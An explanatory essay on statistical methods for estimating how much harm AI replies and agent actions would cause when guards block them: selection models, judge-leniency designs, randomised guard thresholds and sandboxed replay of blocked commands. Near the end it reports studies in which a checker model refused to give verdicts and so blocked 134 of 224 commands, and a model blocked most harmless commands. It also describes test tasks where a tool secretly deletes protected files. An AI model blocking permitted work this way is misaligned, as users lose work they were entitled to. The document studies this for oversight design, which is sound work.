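Suppose a developer asks users, a week after a conversation, to rate any harm that resulted on a scale from 0 (none) to 10 (very severe). It shows a faint request to 100,000 randomly chosen users and a prominent one to another 100,000. The faint request gets a 1% response with a mean severity of 4.0, and the prominent one gets a 5% response with a mean of 3.4. Because chance decided who saw which request, both groups have the same true mean, μ:

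4.0 = μ + 2.67 ρσ

3.4 = μ + 2.06 ρσ

Solving the two equations gives ρσ of about 1.0 and μ of about 1.3, so the mean severity over all users is much lower than the mean of either group of responses.

The randomised request is the instrument. It changes the chance of a response, and the developer assumes it has no other link with the recorded severity. This assumption is called the *exclusion restriction*.

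If the scores in each group have a standard deviation of about 1.2, the 95% interval for μ runs from about 1.0 to 1.6. But that interval takes the normal distribution for granted, and the data describe only the 5% of users who are most willing to respond. If everyone who answers the faint request would also answer the prominent one, the most willing 1% have a mean of 4.0 and the next 4% must have a mean of 3.25. The assumed distribution supplies the mean for the remaining 95%, and other assumptions that fit the same responses give very different answers:

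| Assumption about users who answer neither request | Mean severity over all users |
|---|---|
| None | 0.2 to 9.7 |
| Same mean as the 4% who answer only the prominent request | 3.3 |
| Normal errors | 1.3 |
| Logistic distribution for u, with ε still proportional to u on average | 1.9 |
| Severity falls in a straight line from the most to the least willing user | −10.9 |

The last row is impossible on a scale that starts at zero. The logistic distribution is harder to rule out because it looks much like the normal distribution, with slightly heavier tails. A third request with a 2% response rate would barely help to distinguish them, since the normal model predicts a mean of 3.76 among those responses and the logistic model predicts 3.74. Paying people enough to get a 50% response rate would be more informative, since the predicted means would be 2.1 and 2.4.

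The normal model also has a flaw here. Given the standard deviation of 1.2 among responses to the prominent request, it implies that σ is about 1.5 and that about 19% of all users have a severity below zero.

### Finding an instrument in an AI service

A randomised request is a useful instrument only if it changes the response rate enough. *Correcting nonignorable nonresponse bias in turnout estimation using callback data* (2025) examines a survey whose designers randomised four features, including an advance postcard and the visibility of a prepaid incentive. The paper found no clear sign that the four together affected who responded (p = 0.418), so they made a poor instrument.

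Even a successful request may cover only a narrow range of λ. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023) describes a survey of American professors that randomised who was offered lotteries, donations to charity and reminders. Completion rose from about 1.9% with no incentive or reminder to about 4.5% with all of them, which lowers λ only from 2.44 to 2.11. *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (Bertolotti, Myers and Tham, 2025) used the survey's randomised recruitment to test for selection bias and found little evidence of it. This is mildly reassuring, but the test compares people who were all among the few percent most willing to respond.

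The request might also change the answers people give. A user who wants a large pop-up to go away may click a low number without thinking. If the prominent request lowered scores by 0.2 points, the mean without that effect would have been 3.6, and the corrected estimate for all users would be 2.2 instead of 1.3. The correction multiplies any such effect by more than four. Similarly, *Causal analysis of ordinal treatments and binary outcomes under truncation by death* (2015) notes that people who take part in a survey because of an incentive may be less motivated to answer thoroughly.

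Reviewer workload is another possible instrument. If reviewers contact users to ask what happened after a worrying conversation, and can contact fewer users on busy days, then workload changes the chance that an outcome is recorded. But a faulty update could make reviewers busy and also cause more harm, which would violate the exclusion restriction. Tired reviewers might also record outcomes less accurately. The developer can compare topics and classifier scores on busy and quiet days, and a clear difference would be a reason not to use workload.

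A developer could also assign cases to reviewers at random, if some reviewers follow up more often than others. This fails if the reviewers who follow up more also have a broader idea of what counts as harm, or if managers quietly send difficult cases to specialists. (Differences in leniency can also support estimates that don't assume normal errors.)

### A test against official records

A valid instrument does not guarantee a good estimate. In *Selection in Surveys*, Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues (2021) examined a Norwegian survey about work during the COVID-19 lockdown. Statistics Norway drew a random sample of adults and randomly offered each person no payment, a low payment or a high payment. It also had official records on everyone in the sample, so the researchers could compare each estimate with the truth.

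Official records showed that 57% of the population had a job before the lockdown. Among people who answered the survey, the figure was 65%. Heckman's model, with the payments as the instrument, estimated 83%, which made the error more than three times as large. Assuming a straight-line relationship between employment and willingness to respond gave 77%. Bounds that used the random payments but made no assumption about the people who didn't respond contained the official figure but were wide, running from 34% to 83%.

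The high payment raised the response rate from 45.7% to 51.6%. The people it brought in had earned an estimated $6,806 a month before the lockdown, compared with $3,666 for those who would have answered without payment. Heckman's model extends this trend and so implies that people who refused even the high payment were more likely to have jobs. But people who answered only after a reminder tended to earn less than those who answered before it.

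Dutz and colleagues think there were two kinds of non-responders. Some saw the invitation and decided the payment was too small for their time, while others never saw it. The payments provide information only about the first kind. A model that separated the two, using both the payments and the timing of responses, came closer to the truth.

The faint and prominent requests could easily have the same problem. They probably differ mainly in how many users notice them, so comparing them reveals little about users who notice a request and decline. The developer could log which requests appeared on a user's screen and randomise a reward separately.

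The developer can also test the correction on something it knows about every user, such as the number of messages they sent. It would hide this number for everyone who didn't respond, use the correction to estimate the average for all users, and compare the estimate with the true average. A large error would be a reason not to trust the correction for harm, but a small error would be weaker evidence in its favor, because the hidden causes of harm may differ from those of message count.

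### When harm is a yes-or-no outcome

For a harm rate, the outcome is H, which is 1 or 0. The usual model keeps the selection equation and sets H = 1 if xβ + ε > 0, with σ fixed at 1. It then estimates both equations at once by *maximum likelihood*, which means choosing the values of β, γ and ρ that make the recorded data most probable. Each case adds one of three terms to the log of that probability:

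| Case | Term |
|---|---|
| Observed and harmful | ln Φ₂(xβ, wγ, ρ) |
| Observed and harmless | ln Φ₂(−xβ, wγ, −ρ) |
| Not observed | ln Φ(−wγ) |

Here Φ₂(a, b, ρ) is the probability that two standard normal variables with correlation ρ fall below a and b respectively. The estimated harm rate is the average of Φ(xβ) over all cases.

Freedman and Sekhon (2010) warn in *Endogeneity in Probit Response Models* against using the two-step method for yes-or-no outcomes, because adding λ removes the bias in a linear regression but not in a probit model. They simulated 500 samples of 1,000 people, with a ρ of 0.6 and outcomes recorded for about 64% of each sample. The true effect of the one recorded feature was 0.75. The uncorrected estimates averaged 0.73, the two-step estimates 0.82 and the joint estimates 0.75.

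The two-step method did better on the intercept, which matters more for a harm rate. The average coefficients imply an overall rate of 26% without a correction, 20% with the two-step method and 21% with the joint method, compared with a true rate of 21%. The joint method was more accurate on both counts, though, and conditions were favorable because the model was correct.

Freedman and Sekhon found that the joint method's likelihood can have nearly flat stretches where standard software stops before reaching the maximum, especially when the recorded features vary little. A developer should therefore start the search from several values of ρ and check that they all give the same answer.

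Even the correct maximum of the likelihood may leave ρ almost unknown. The manual for Stata's *heckprobit* command, which fits this model, includes a made-up selection problem using data on 95 households. The estimate of ρ is −0.70, with a 95% interval from −0.999 to 0.96. That is nearly the whole possible range, even though the example has a variable that appears only in the selection equation.

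### The case against using it without an instrument

Many researchers have used Heckman's model with the same features in both equations. The standard criticism is that the estimate then depends on the assumed error distribution. Without an instrument, λ is a function only of features that already affect the outcome. The model can separate selection from the features' direct effects only because it assumes that λ follows a particular curve and that the direct effects have a different shape, usually a straight line. If a feature's true effect is curved, the curvature can show up as selection in the estimates.

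In *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty*, Howe (2026) measured how much an instrument helps when neural networks predict the outcome. In the simulation, half the cases had recorded outcomes and ρ was 0.9. Howe checked how often 90% prediction intervals contained the actual outcome in regions where at most 30% of cases had recorded outcomes.

The two-step correction's intervals contained the outcome 88.9% of the time with an instrument and 40.3% of the time without one, compared with 28.8% for uncorrected networks. Weighting reached only 43.1%, even with an instrument and the exact selection probabilities.

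The errors in this simulation were normal, so a wrong assumption about their distribution doesn't explain the failure. A neural network can learn almost any curve, including λ, so without an instrument it can absorb the selection bias into its predictions.

Intervals can also have good coverage when the predictions are poor. Without an instrument, the joint method's intervals contained the outcome 84.7% of the time, mainly because they were very wide. Its average prediction was off by 0.58, more than the standard deviation of the errors (0.5), and it estimated ρ as 0.14.

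Howe also fitted the model to scores from Papers with Code, a website that collected AI benchmark results. Researchers choose which benchmarks to report, and Howe had no instrument for that choice. In 8 of 13 fits, the estimate of ρ was at its limit of 1 or −1. An estimate at the limit usually means that the data can't separate selection from the outcome, so a developer who gets one should discard it.

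One reply to the criticism is a sensitivity analysis that reports results for several values of ρ. If the developer had shown only the prominent request, with its mean of 3.4, the corrected mean would be 3.4 at ρ = 0, 2.6 at ρ = 0.3 and 1.6 at ρ = 0.6.

Another reply is to drop the assumption that the errors are normally distributed. *Semiparametric* versions replace ρσλ with an unknown smooth function of the response probability, g(p), and estimate its shape from the data. Others keep a full model of the errors but make their distribution more flexible. Howe mentions one by Eoghan O'Neill that combines decision trees with errors that needn't be normal.

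Semiparametric versions work well for estimating the effects of features, given a good instrument, but are much less useful for estimating an average. The developer can estimate only the sum μ + g(p), and only at response rates that actually occur. Since g(p) is zero when everyone responds, the developer can isolate μ only if some group has a response rate close to 100%. In that case it could use that group's average, provided it had chosen the group at random. With response rates of 1% and 5%, dropping the assumption of a normal distribution leaves the mean over all users unidentified.

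### Using a known rate or an expert's judgment

Other knowledge can sometimes replace an instrument. Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2024), in *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing*, studied medical tests, where a result exists only if a doctor decides to test the patient. In their model, a patient's risk depends on recorded features and an unrecorded factor, such as how ill the patient looks. The chance of a test rises with that risk but may also depend on other things, such as screening policy. They prove that Heckman's model is a special case of theirs in which the outcome is numerical and the errors are normal.

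They add two kinds of constraint. A *prevalence constraint* uses outside statistics to fix the share of the whole population that has the disease. An *expertise constraint* assumes that certain features affect the chance of a test only through the patient's risk. For instance, height might slightly affect the risk of cancer, but a doctor wouldn't order a scan because of height alone. Comparing height's effect on testing with its effect on cancer helps show how strongly doctors respond to risk, including risk that isn't captured in the records. An instrument, by contrast, affects testing but not the disease.

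The researchers applied the model to 54,746 younger women in the UK Biobank, a large health database. About 51% had a mammogram within ten years, and 3% of those were diagnosed with breast cancer. Based on outside statistics, the rate for all the women was 2%, which implies a rate of about 1% among those without a mammogram.

Without the prevalence constraint, the model estimated that cancer risk rises and then falls with age, which contradicts medical evidence. With it, the age trend was more plausible. The model's predictions were also consistent with later diagnoses among untested women who came back for another visit. Of those in the top fifth for predicted risk, 4.1% were diagnosed with cancer in the follow-up period, compared with 1.6% in the bottom fifth. These women had chosen to return, so they may not represent all untested women.

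A developer can't use a prevalence constraint to estimate its overall harm rate, because that rate is the constraint. But if a thorough survey has already measured the overall rate, the constraint could help estimate how harm varies by topic or type of user.

The expertise constraint might suit human reviewers who decide which users to contact. The developer could assume that the medicine a user asks about affects this decision only through the risk of harm. This assumption would be wrong if reviewers gave extra attention to medicines in the news. It is harder to defend when users decide whether to respond, because they aren't experts trying to find the most harmful cases.

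### Rare harms and very low response rates

In the example of the faint and prominent requests, the developer could instead count users who report a serious harm. If 5 of the 1,000 people who answer the faint request report one, and 25 of the 5,000 who answer the prominent request do, both rates are 0.5%. The joint model then estimates that ρ is zero and the overall harm rate is 0.5%.

However, a count of 5 is consistent with an expected count anywhere from 1.6 to 11.7. If the rate among responses to the prominent request is exactly 0.5%, an expected count of 1.6 corresponds to a ρ of about −0.5 and an overall harm rate of about 11%, while an expected count of 11.7 corresponds to a ρ of about 0.5 and an overall harm rate of about 0.04%. The first harm rate is over 200 times the second, even without allowing for chance in the count of 25.

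A hundred times as many users would narrow this range a lot, but the estimate would depend even more on the assumption of normality. A harm rate of 0.04% puts the threshold for harm more than three standard deviations from the mean, and a 1% response rate puts the threshold for responding more than two standard deviations from the mean. The estimate therefore depends on the joint distribution far into both tails, where small departures from normality can change the result severalfold.

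The developer may do better by concentrating on fewer people. Suppose it picks 2,000 users at random, contacts them repeatedly and pays them enough that 90% answer. If 0.5% of those who answer report a serious harm, the worst-case bounds on the harm rate are 0.45% and 10.45%, before allowing for sampling error. That range is still wide, but calculating it requires no instrument and no assumption about the error terms.

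## Learning from reviewers and settings that let different amounts through

A survey can't fill in the outcomes of blocked responses, because users can't report the effects of a reply they never got. But some reviewers let more through than others, and a developer can set the same guard loosely or strictly. If a lenient reviewer or setting allowed cases that a strict one would have stopped, the record contains their outcomes. Researchers first applied this idea to court decisions.

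### Contraction

Contraction, the method that Lakkaraju and her co-authors proposed in *The Selective Labels Problem*, requires no guesses about what jailed defendants would have done. Suppose two judges each hear 1,000 similar cases. The lenient judge releases 900 defendants, and 90 of them fail to return to court. The stricter judge releases 800, and 70 fail. A researcher can test an algorithm against the stricter judge in four steps:

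1. Take the 900 defendants the lenient judge released, whose outcomes are all on record.
2. Have the algorithm rank them by predicted risk, without seeing those outcomes.
3. Hold the 100 riskiest on paper, which brings the release rate down to the stricter judge's 80%.
4. Count the failures among the 800 who remain.

If 40 of the 100 held defendants had failed, the algorithm is left with 50 failures per 1,000 defendants, compared with 70 for the stricter judge at the same release rate. Holding 100 defendants at random would have left about 80, so the stricter judge did better than chance but worse than the algorithm.

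The researcher can also fix the number of failures and compare detentions. If the 40 riskiest defendants include 20 of the failures, detaining only those 40 reduces failures to 70, the same number as under the stricter judge, with 60 fewer people in jail.

Contraction works only if the judges' cases are comparable. If the lenient judge mostly heard minor cases, the 900 released defendants would make any algorithm look safer than it is. Courts often assign cases by which judge is on duty, which can be close to random. At least one judge must also release more people than the algorithm would and have heard enough cases for a reliable count.

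The method can't evaluate a release rate above 90%, because nobody knows what the 100 people jailed by the lenient judge would have done. The figure of 50 failures applies only to a combined policy, in which the lenient judge jails 100 people and the algorithm then jails another 100. An algorithm working alone might have released some of the people the judge jailed.

A company could use contraction where employees approve an AI agent's commands before they run. It would take the commands that the most lenient approver allowed, simulate blocking the ones a classifier rates riskiest, and compare the remaining harm with the harm from commands a stricter approver allowed. This could show that the classifier would do better than the strict approvers, but not that the company could safely approve more commands.

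### The New York bail study

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, applied contraction to judges' release decisions in New York City. Their data cover 758,027 defendants who were arrested between 2008 and 2013 and had a release decision. In the sample they analyzed, judges released 73.6% of defendants, and 15.2% of those released missed a court date. New York law requires judges to consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court, so the researchers trained their algorithm to predict that risk.

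The study compared judges working in the same borough and courthouse, in the same month and on the same day of the week. Within these groups, defendants' recorded features were not clearly related to how lenient the judge was. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants, and the release rates for the other fifths were 6.6 to 22.3 percentage points lower.

The second most lenient fifth of judges jailed 6.6 percentage points more of their defendants than the most lenient fifth and had 9.9% fewer missed court dates. If the algorithm had chosen the same number of extra defendants to jail, the reduction would have been 20.1%. It could have matched the judges' 9.9% reduction by jailing 2.8 points more. On average across the four stricter groups, the algorithm needed about half as many extra detentions as the judges to achieve the same reduction.

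Part of this success could have come from the lenient judges. If they were unusually good at noticing danger signs missing from the records, the algorithm would have started with an unusually safe group. Kleinberg and colleagues tested this by training an algorithm only on people whom the most lenient judges released, then predicting outcomes for people whom stricter judges released. If the lenient judges had this skill, the predictions would have been too low, but they closely matched the actual outcomes.

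Contraction can only add detentions. To estimate what would happen if the algorithm decided every case, the researchers also needed outcomes for people whom judges had jailed. They estimated these outcomes from released defendants with similar records, which assumes that outcomes are missing at random. On that assumption, the algorithm could have cut missed court dates by 24.7% at the same release rate, or cut the number of people in jail by about 42% without increasing missed court dates.

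Kleinberg and colleagues give an example of how the assumption could fail. Judges might jail every young defendant with a gang tattoo, which the records don't mention, and the algorithm might then release such people because it takes them for ordinary young defendants. The researchers ran two checks:

- They split the gains into those from jailing high-risk people and those from releasing low-risk people. Most came from jailing high-risk people, whose outcomes were on record.
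- They assumed that everyone jailed by the most lenient judges would have missed a court date if released. The reduction in missed court dates fell to 58% of the main estimate, or about 14%. The reduction in the jail population fell to 44% of the main estimate, or about 19%.

The second check shows how random assignment can narrow worst-case bounds. If a stricter judge jailed 30% of similar defendants but the most lenient judges jailed 15%, the researchers have to assume the worst about only that 15%.

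These gains are simulated and assume that judges would always follow the algorithm. Dyevre (2026), in *Man and machine*, reviewed the evidence from courts and concluded that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Ben-Michael and Greiner (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, report a randomised trial of a different pretrial risk tool. Its recommendations did not make judges' cash bail decisions more accurate, and replacing the judge with the risk score or a language model made accuracy worse. The New York result is therefore good evidence about one algorithm and one court system, but a developer shouldn't assume that its own classifier would outperform its reviewers.

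### Extrapolating to a judge who releases everyone

If a judge released everyone, the failure rate among that judge's defendants would be the rate for all defendants. No judge does, but failure rates across many judges with different release rates may follow a trend that can be extended to a release rate of 100%. In the earlier example, 8.75% of the defendants released by the stricter judge failed (70 of 800), as did 10% of those released by the lenient judge (90 of 900). A straight line through these two points reaches 11.25% at a release rate of 100%.

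This uses the judge as an instrument, which would not be valid if lenient judges also supervised people more closely after release.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) applies this approach to 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. Judges there see an algorithm's recommendation but can override it. Misconduct meant missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ended. A straight line fitted to the judges' results gave a misconduct rate of 14.7% for all defendants (standard error 1.0 percentage point), and a more flexible curve gave 13.5% (standard error 1.3 points).

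Both estimates are below the 15.9% rate among the people judges released. Taken literally, this means that judges jailed people who were safer on average than those they released. But the gap between 14.7% and 15.9% is only slightly larger than the standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

To estimate how the algorithm would perform if it made all the decisions, the researchers repeated the extrapolation using only defendants below a given risk score. This gave the estimated misconduct rate if the algorithm released exactly those people. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate and estimated that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points.

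Without random assignment, worst-case and best-case assumptions about jailed defendants would have put the share of judges who did worse anywhere from 0% to 98%. In another check, the researchers extended the trend only as far as the most lenient judge at each risk score, made worst-case assumptions about everyone else, and still found that at least 87% of judges did worse. This bound is tight because some judges released everyone with a low risk score, so few outcomes were missing for those defendants. A developer whose most lenient reviewer still blocks a fifth of doubtful cases would have to extrapolate much further.

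### Reviewers who let different people through

Judges differ in whom they release as well as in how many. The usual method for instruments assumes *monotonicity*, which here means that a lenient judge would release everyone a stricter judge would, plus some others. (This is unrelated to the earlier monotonicity assumption about flagged and unflagged conversations.)

In the two-judge example, the lenient judge released 100 more people and had 20 more failures. If the lenient judge released everyone the stricter one would have, this suggests that 20% of the extra people failed. Suppose instead that the lenient judge released 150 people whom the stricter one would have jailed, and jailed 50 whom the stricter one would have released. If 21 of the 150 failed and 1 of the 50 would have failed if released, the difference is still 20 failures per 100 extra releases, but only 14% of the 150 failed.

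Angelova and colleagues found clear signs that monotonicity fails in their data. Among judges with the same release rate, the misconduct rate at the 90th percentile was 6.6 percentage points higher than at the 10th. Misconduct rates were also no higher among more lenient judges, although they would be if every judge jailed the riskiest people first.

Their extrapolation doesn't need monotonicity if lenient and strict judges are equally skilled on average, because individual differences in skill then average out along the line. If the lenient judges are more skilled, the line is too flat and the estimate for all defendants is too low. In the example, if the judge who released 90% had been only as skilled as the stricter judge, the failure rate might have been 11% instead of 10%, and the line would have reached 13.25% instead of 11.25%.

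Bounds avoid the problem. Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, derive bounds that hold however the decision-makers choose, provided that assignment is random and affects the recorded outcome only through the decision. Let Z be the decision-maker. Manski's worst-case bounds then hold for every value z:

P(H=1, S=1 | Z=z) ≤ P(H=1) ≤ P(H=1, S=1 | Z=z) + P(S=0 | Z=z)

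Because everyone draws from the same pool of cases, all these ranges must contain the same true rate. The researcher can therefore take the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound. Suppose a third judge releases 850 of 1,000 defendants, and 110 of them fail:

| Judge | Released | Failed | Range for all defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 900 | 90 | 9% to 19% |
| Third | 850 | 110 | 11% to 26% |
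| Strict | 800 | 70 | 7% to 27% |
| All three together | | | 11% to 19% |

The third judge released fewer people than the lenient judge but had more failures, which is impossible under monotonicity. That judge's poor choices narrow the combined range because they reveal more failures. D'Amour explains a similar result from Ben-Michael and his co-authors, who combined two groups of a randomised trial and got tighter bounds on an untested algorithm than the most lenient group alone would give.

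The ranges can also reveal a false assumption. If a fourth judge had 200 failures per 1,000 defendants, the true rate would have to be at least 20%, but it is at most 19% based on the lenient judge's record. Unless the conflict were due to chance, either the judges' cases would not be comparable or their decisions would affect outcomes in some other way.

### Randomising a guard's threshold

A developer that can choose a guard's threshold at random doesn't need to find lenient and strict reviewers. Suppose 0.20% of all cases end in harm under a strict setting that blocks 4% of cases, and 0.35% do under a loose setting that blocks 1%. The loose setting lets through an extra 3% of cases, and an extra 0.15% of all cases end in harm, so 5% of the cases between the two thresholds end in harm when let through.

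Monotonicity holds exactly when the developer uses one classifier with two thresholds, because the loose setting lets through everything that the strict setting does. It might not hold with two different classifiers, because each might block some cases that the other allows.

To estimate the unguarded harm rate, the developer also needs the harm rate among the 1% of cases that even the loose setting blocks. If none of these cases are harmful, the unguarded rate is 0.35%, and if all are, it is 1.35%. If they are harmful as often as the cases between the thresholds, it is 0.35% + 5% × 1%, or 0.40%. But these cases have the highest classifier scores, so if harm is more common at higher scores, more than 5% of them are harmful and 0.40% is a lower bound.

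A middle setting would show how fast the harm rate rises with the score. If it blocks 2% of cases and harm occurs in 0.28% of all cases, then 4% of the cases between the strict and middle thresholds are harmful, compared with 7% between the middle and loose ones. If the harm rate keeps rising beyond the loose threshold, the unguarded rate is at least 0.42%. If a thorough study had shown that at most 40% of the cases that even the loose setting blocks are harmful, the unguarded rate could be no higher than 0.75%.

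Chen, Li and Mao also give a formula for a single estimate. With two settings, it amounts to dividing the difference in harm by the difference in the share let through. This gives a harm rate of 5% for *all* cases, which is well outside the bounds of 0.35% to 1.35%. The formula requires, roughly, that the extra cases let through are typical of all cases, but a guard that works properly blocks unusually risky ones. The 5% therefore applies only to cases between the two thresholds.

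The developer still has to identify which delivered cases are harmful. If reviewers read 10,000 random cases under each setting, they can expect to find 20 harmful ones under the strict setting and 35 under the loose one. Allowing for chance, the harm rate among cases scoring between the thresholds could then be anywhere from almost zero to about 10%. Reviewers can work more efficiently by using the classifier's scores to select delivered cases between the thresholds and reading only those. If 50 of 1,000 such cases are harmful, the 95% interval for their harm rate is about 3.8% to 6.5%.

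This also makes the experiment less harmful. Giving 500,000 conversations the loose setting instead of the strict one would cause about 750 more harmful conversations. Giving it to about 33,000 would be enough to produce 1,000 cases between the thresholds and would cause about 50 more harmful conversations.

Reading those cases doesn't show what users do after a block. A user who gets no answer may rephrase the question and get a harmful answer on the second attempt, in which case the strict setting prevents less harm than it seems to. Comparing total harm under the two settings includes this effect only if the developer randomises by user. If it randomises by conversation, a user blocked under the strict setting can try again under the loose one.

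In court, the other cases a judge hears can affect each decision. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) shows that an experiment can therefore underestimate the effect of a decision aid if researchers randomise only by case and not by judge. The same could happen with human reviewers of AI actions, because a reviewer who sees a classifier's warnings on half the cases may become more suspicious of the other half.

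### Letting doubtful cases through on purpose

In the 1990s the computer scientists David Helmbold, Nick Littlestone and Philip Long described the *apple tasting* problem, in which a learner has to accept or reject each apple and finds out whether it was good only by accepting it. A learner who wrongly rejects a certain kind of apple never discovers the mistake. A guard with a fixed threshold has the same problem, because it never lets through the cases that could show it is too strict.

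People sometimes avoid this by being inconsistent. In *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, a study of résumé screening, Cowgill (2020) argues that noisy human decisions work like small experiments. If recruiters occasionally interview candidates they would normally reject, an algorithm trained on the results can learn that the usual rejections were mistaken. If the recruiters are too consistent, the algorithm will copy or worsen their bias. An automated guard is usually far more consistent than a recruiter, so its developer has to add randomness deliberately.

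Letting a case through can be worthwhile even when the developer expects it to do slightly more harm than good. Suppose a guard blocks a certain kind of request, and 1,000 more will arrive. The developer thinks there is a 50% chance that all the replies would be harmless and a 50% chance that 10% of them would be harmful. A harmless reply is worth 1 point to users, and a harmful one does 20 points of damage. The next reply has an expected value of −0.05 points, so a developer who considers only that reply would block it.

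Suppose the developer instead lets replies through until the first harmful one. If the requests are safe, users gain 1,000 points. If they aren't, the first harm comes after nine harmless replies on average, for a loss of 11 points. Averaged over the two possibilities, the plan gains about 495 points. But if a harmful reply did 2,000 points of damage, the same plan would lose about 495 points on average.

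Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, works out the best policy for a more general case. All applicants look the same, and each has an unknown chance p of success. Accepting a success earns 1 − c, accepting a failure costs c, and rejecting earns nothing. Someone who knew p would accept everyone if p were above c and nobody otherwise. Someone who doesn't know p has an estimate p̂ based on n outcomes, and the value of the best policy is

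V(n, p̂) = max{0, p̂ − c + γ[p̂ V(n+1, p̂₊) + (1 − p̂) V(n+1, p̂₋)]}

Here p̂₊ and p̂₋ are the revised estimates after a success and a failure, and γ < 1 is the weight on the next decision relative to the current one. The term p̂ − c is the expected immediate gain, and the term with γ is the value of future decisions, including the value of what the decision-maker learns from the next outcome. The decision-maker should accept as long as the sum of the two terms is positive.

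The decision-maker should therefore be lenient at first, accepting applicants even when p̂ is somewhat below c. As outcomes accumulate, each new one adds less information, and the lowest acceptable p̂ rises toward c. If p̂ falls below that limit, the decision-maker should reject everyone from then on. In Wei's example, with c = 0.8, further exploration gains little after about 100 outcomes.

This policy can lead to a permanent mistake, because an unlucky run of early failures may end the experiment even if p is above c. If the goal is instead to maximize the average reward over an endless future, Wei proves that the best policies always keep some chance of acceptance. This is because a finite number of failed tests doesn't lower that average, while wrongly rejecting everyone forever does.

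For a guard, this would mean always letting a small random share of blocked cases through. Suppose the developer had delivered a random 200 of the 20,000 conversations that the guard blocked in the week of traffic, and found that 30 were harmful. The estimate would then be about 3,000 harmful conversations among the 20,000 (95% interval about 2,100 to 4,100). Adding the 3,164 harmful conversations that the audit estimated among delivered ones gives an unguarded harm rate of about 0.62%.

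Those 30 conversations would have done real harm, and the developer would have chosen to allow it. This is easiest to defend when three conditions hold:

- **The harm is minor.** A guard that blocks rude jokes is a reasonable place to experiment.
- **Someone can undo it.** An AI agent can try a doubtful change to files that have a recent backup.
- **The people at risk have agreed.** Users can volunteer for a looser setting after reading what might go wrong, but they can't consent for others. A user who asks for a stranger's home address is not the person in danger.

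The man who wants to stop taking his medicine could consent to a test, but a bad answer might still permanently harm him, so the developer would need a further safeguard, such as a nurse who calls him the same day.

No gain in information would justify a test that releases help with making a biological weapon. A single success could kill many people who never agreed to the risk, and nobody could take the instructions back. The test would also yield very little information unless a disaster happened, since ruling out a disaster rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 releases without a disaster.

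The developer can leave such cases out of the random draw and assume the worst about them. If 500 of the 20,000 blocked conversations are too dangerous to deliver, excluding them adds only 0.05 percentage points to the width of the range for the unguarded harm rate. To learn more about those 500, the developer needs tests that don't deliver anything to a user.

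## Estimating what blocked and refused actions would have done

If the guard blocks a reply after the model has written it, the log contains the draft. Reviewers can then grade the draft as they would a delivered reply.

Suppose reviewers read a random 500 of the week's 20,000 blocked drafts and judge 150 of them (30%) harmful. That implies about 6,000 harmful drafts among those blocked. Adding the audit's estimate of 3,164 harmful delivered conversations gives an unguarded harm rate of about 0.92% (95% interval about 0.81% to 1.02%). Without the review, the rate could have been anywhere from 0.32%, if none of the blocked drafts were harmful, to 2.3%, if all of them were. The review also implies that the guard's recall is about 65% and that about 14,000 of its 20,000 blocks stopped harmless replies.

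Reviewers' false alarms matter less here than in the audit, because harm is common among blocked drafts. If reviewers catch 90% of harmful drafts and pass 90% of harmless ones, the Rogan-Gladen formula lowers the estimated harmful share from 30% to 25% and the estimated unguarded rate to 0.82%. In the audit, the same specificity would have produced about 1,000 false alarms, compared with 12 harmful conversations.

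The bigger problem is that a draft has no consequences to examine. In the earlier example where the developer delivered 200 blocked conversations, only 15% were harmful, which is too far below the reviewers' rate for blocked drafts to be chance. One possible reason is that reviewers who know a guard blocked a draft expect to find harm in it. Mixing in delivered replies, as in the audit, would prevent this. Another is that a delivered conversation includes the user's next message, which even careful reviewers of a draft can't see, and which may show that he is a pharmacist or has already called his doctor.

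Some drafts are also incomplete. A guard that checks a reply as the model writes it may stop the model partway, and a draft that lists reasons to stop taking a medicine might have gone on to warn against stopping. If a guard blocks the user's request before the model replies, there is no draft, but the developer can have the model write one offline.

### Why a refusal leaves nothing to grade

When the model itself declines, it never writes a harmful answer that could be recovered. This gap doesn't affect the unguarded harm rate, since removing the guards would leave the model's own refusals in place. It does matter to a developer who is thinking of making the model refuse less.

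Asking the model the same question many times helps a little. If it refuses 96 times out of 100 and one of its four answers is harmful, the chance of harm from that question is about 1%. But four answers are weak evidence of what a more willing model would write in the other 96 cases. The developer could get more answers by retraining the model or steering its internal activity, but each method produces a different model with different answers. What the model would have said if it hadn't refused therefore depends on how the developer stops it from refusing.

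Refusals can also distort a grader's measured accuracy. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied the automatic checks that decide whether the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code may run a command. When the researchers sent Claude Code's recorded requests to a stronger model, the number of unauthorized actions approved fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but the number of actions wrongly blocked rose from 23 to 134 out of 224. The stronger model had refused to give a verdict in all 197 cases that reached the check's second stage, and Claude Code treats a missing verdict as a block.

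### Running the command in a copy

When a guard blocks an agent's command, the full command is on record, but reading it may not reveal what it would have done. In an example from *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile, and the agent proposes `make clean && make`. In one project this deletes only files that the next build will recreate, but in another the project's own definition of "clean" also deletes the source code and its history.

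The Caper system takes a snapshot of the agent's isolated working environment, runs the command there with the network off, and records what happens. A language model then reads a short report of changed files, attempted connections and any passwords or keys the command read, and compares these effects with the user's request. If the model blocks the command, Caper restores the snapshot.

Wu and colleagues tested a language model's ability to block harmful commands on 102 tasks in which a tool secretly deletes or overwrites a protected file, and on 102 harmless twins with the same request and command. When the model saw only the dialogue, it blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. Asking it to predict the command's effects first did not change that figure. When it saw the observed effects, it blocked 1.0% of the harmless twins and stopped the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks.

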